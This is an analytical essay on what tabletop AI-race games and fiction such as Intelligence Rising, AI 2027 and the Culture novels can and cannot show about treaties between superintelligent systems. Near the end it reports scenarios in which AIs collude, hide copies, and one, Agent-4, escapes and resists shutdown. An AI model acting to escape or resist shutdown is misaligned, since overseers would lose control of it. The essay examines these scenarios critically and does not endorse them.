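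In a tabletop exercise, the designer sets the starting conditions and other people make the decisions, so no single author controls the ending. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours. Most of these games had 8 to 12 players, though five at conferences had between 20 and 60. An earlier report, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), drew lessons from 30 games of a previous version.

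The players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses up to two political actions and decides what its AI researchers will work on. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator works out what happens, often with dice.

The game often produces a multipolar world because several teams reach the most advanced AI on the final turn. Theft of models or research secrets is among the most common events, as in *AI 2027* and its 2026 successor. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacks to stop the leader from finishing. Military conflict has never improved an ending, and a few games have included nuclear weapons.

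Much of what happens next depends on the rules. Each team that builds advanced AI rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good result is 80 percent with one system and only 51 percent with three. In effect, the rules treat safe systems as unable to contain an unsafe one. Players can't test that assumption, although it largely determines whether having several systems is good for people.

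The game also stops soon after the advanced systems appear, so it can show how a multipolar world begins but not whether it lasts. The approaching end may also affect behaviour, because a player with ten minutes left, unlike the Culture's Minds, has almost nothing to lose by betraying the others. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the choice of delaying their most advanced AI because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to. This result is striking, but it would be more convincing if players had known that the game might continue for another ten turns.

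### Treaties in two sets of games

Kokotajlo says grand treaties happen "quite often" in the AI Futures Project's exercises. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that few games of *Intelligence Rising* produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, and that somebody usually broke the agreements that were reached.

Kokotajlo gave no number of games or treaties, so it is hard to tell how much the two disagree. A treaty signed in the last hour and never tested would count as a success in one set of games and might have collapsed in the other. The AI Futures Project's exercises also have people playing AIs, while players in *Intelligence Rising* represent only governments and companies.

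The frequent betrayals in *Intelligence Rising* may sound worse than they are. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each one in secret whether it wants to comply or try to cheat. If four teams each cheat with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^4.

This passes 50 percent when *p* is only about 16 percent, so a treaty can fail in most games even if nearly every team that signs it is honest. The direct question may also give players the idea of cheating, though real governments would have years to think of it themselves.

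The records are also thin. Facilitators completed the standard report for only 17 of the 43 games. The published findings rely on the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could bias the findings. Most players came from Europe or North America. They tended to portray China as more consistent and careful than the United States, which may reflect their opinions of the two countries more than how either would behave.

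### Why players are poor stand-ins for superintelligent systems

A person playing a superintelligent system in a tabletop exercise can't be smarter than they are, copy themselves, read a rival's code or check a thousand possible treaties in a few hours. If the group needs a brilliant plan, the player declares that the system has one and the facilitator decides whether it works, so the result depends on what the people in the room find believable.

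Players also bring human habits to the games. They may keep a promise because they would be embarrassed to break it in front of a colleague, or break one because betrayal makes the game more exciting. They also know they won't die if an attack fails. A real system might be much more ruthless or much more patient than the players, and the games offer no way to tell.

Participants' existing beliefs can shape the policy advice that comes out of a scenario exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave its first owner an important advantage recommended a more aggressive response. The exercises showed how this assumption affected the recommendations, but they couldn't show whether it was right.

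Games are better evidence about the period before superintelligence, when people will still make the main decisions. At least 39 of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games included someone who worked on AI development or governance, or was training to. The games show that such people often race, steal from one another and leave negotiations too late, but they don't show what their machines would do afterwards.

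### Conflict, characters and borrowed endings

Novelists have a stronger reason than planners to favour conflict, because they need to entertain. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) lists this need among the pressures that make fiction a poor guide. *Excession* shows the Culture during a crisis because centuries in which the Minds quietly ran their ships would bore readers. If every novel about a civilisation is set during a conspiracy, the civilisation can seem to be in constant danger even if it has only one serious conspiracy in a thousand years. But an author who wants to write another book also needs the civilisation to survive. Banks's novels therefore exaggerate how often the Culture is in danger, and perhaps how well it copes.

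The characters also have to be comprehensible. Avin describes a pressure to give AI a body, since a robot is easier to picture than a network of programs. A character with one body, like most of the AIs in *Reign of Steel*, is easier to write than a system with hidden copies. It is also much easier to deter, which affects stability.

Similar problems affect negotiations. An author can't write a bargain that only a superintelligence could devise, so the systems make one that a clever person might make. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 accepts a poor share of space, perhaps because the author didn't think of a better offer.

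The same author openly explained where the ending came from. An early version had no Consensus-1, and in another version it enforced a treaty that served many nations. Both ran into problems, so the author took the idea of a secret deal and an enforcer from *AI 2027*. The author said the similarity could reflect either a lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality". The author also chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. The appearance of an enforcer called Consensus-1 in three endings is therefore much weaker support than if three groups had invented one separately.

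Other premises made a deal easier to reach. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and the American government reacts more competently. A less competent government might have ignored Elara-3's advice and kept racing.

Scenario writers also read and advise one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the CFG's twenty experts, and Juijn, a CFG author, gave feedback on the 2026 scenario. The RAND team cites *AI 2027* as a detailed example of how AIs might collude. Sharing work this way is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it also spreads the same assumptions. In scenarios from all three organisations, an accident makes people more careful: dead patients in the 2026 scenario, damaged infrastructure in The Corked Bottle, and a major incident in Diplomacy. They give less attention to worlds where the accident never comes or comes too late.

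### Why detail is persuasive

A scenario becomes less likely with every detail that might turn out differently, even though details usually make it more convincing. Suppose a path to a treaty has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole path has a probability of

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26.

A reader who finds every step believable can easily finish with the impression that the ending is about 80 percent likely.

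The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that even professional forecasters make this mistake. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates because naming a cause made the suspension easier to imagine, even though an invasion was only one of many possible causes.

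An ending can be more likely than any single path to it, because other paths may lead there too. If a second route to the same treaty also had a 26 percent chance, and the two couldn't both happen, the treaty's chance would be at least 52 percent. Objecting to one implausible step in *AI 2027* may therefore barely weaken its conclusion. The objection matters much more if every route to that conclusion needs the step, just as every lasting treaty needs some way to deal with cheating.

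To last, a peace has to survive every crisis, just as the Culture has to defeat every would-be conqueror. A story in which a peace survives many crises may therefore describe a lucky case, even if each escape is believable.

### Fiction as evidence and as a test

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to citing films like *The Matrix* or *Terminator* in discussions of AI's future. The events in a film never happened, so they can't serve as examples of what AI tends to do. A storyteller also has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, including those that nobody could know, while a careful forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes and leaves most of the details open.

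Yudkowsky thought the harm could happen even when nobody believed the story. People who begin with *The Matrix* discuss how the real future might resemble or differ from it, so they stay too close to the film and hardly consider the many futures that no film has shown. They may also remember vivid scenes as if they had happened. A discussion that begins with the Culture could go wrong in the same way, though it would probably leave the participants too hopeful.

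This is a strong argument against using stories to estimate how often rival systems would make peace, but a weaker one against using them to test someone's reasoning. If someone claims that superintelligent systems would keep a treaty because it benefits them all, a novelist can ask what happens when one of them secretly breaks it. The treaty in *Reign of Steel* has no court or enforcer, so the question comes up almost at once. Tokyo's hidden minds are fictional, but they reveal a gap that a real treaty like this would also have.

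Writing a scenario can help its author notice a gap in a plan. The 2026 scenario needed some way to check what computers were doing before Consensus-1 was ready, and writing it convinced the author that research on hardware for this was more important than they had thought. That lesson doesn't depend on the story coming true, because anyone who planned the same treaty would face the same year without an enforcer.

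One scenario can also reveal an assumption in another. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 accepts its shutdown with little resistance. After reading the 2026 scenario, in which Agent-4 escapes, Kokotajlo admitted that the lack of resistance was a flaw in the earlier ending. *AI 2027* needs to explain why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, or why it fails, and doesn't do so convincingly. The escape in the 2026 scenario still isn't evidence that a real system would succeed.
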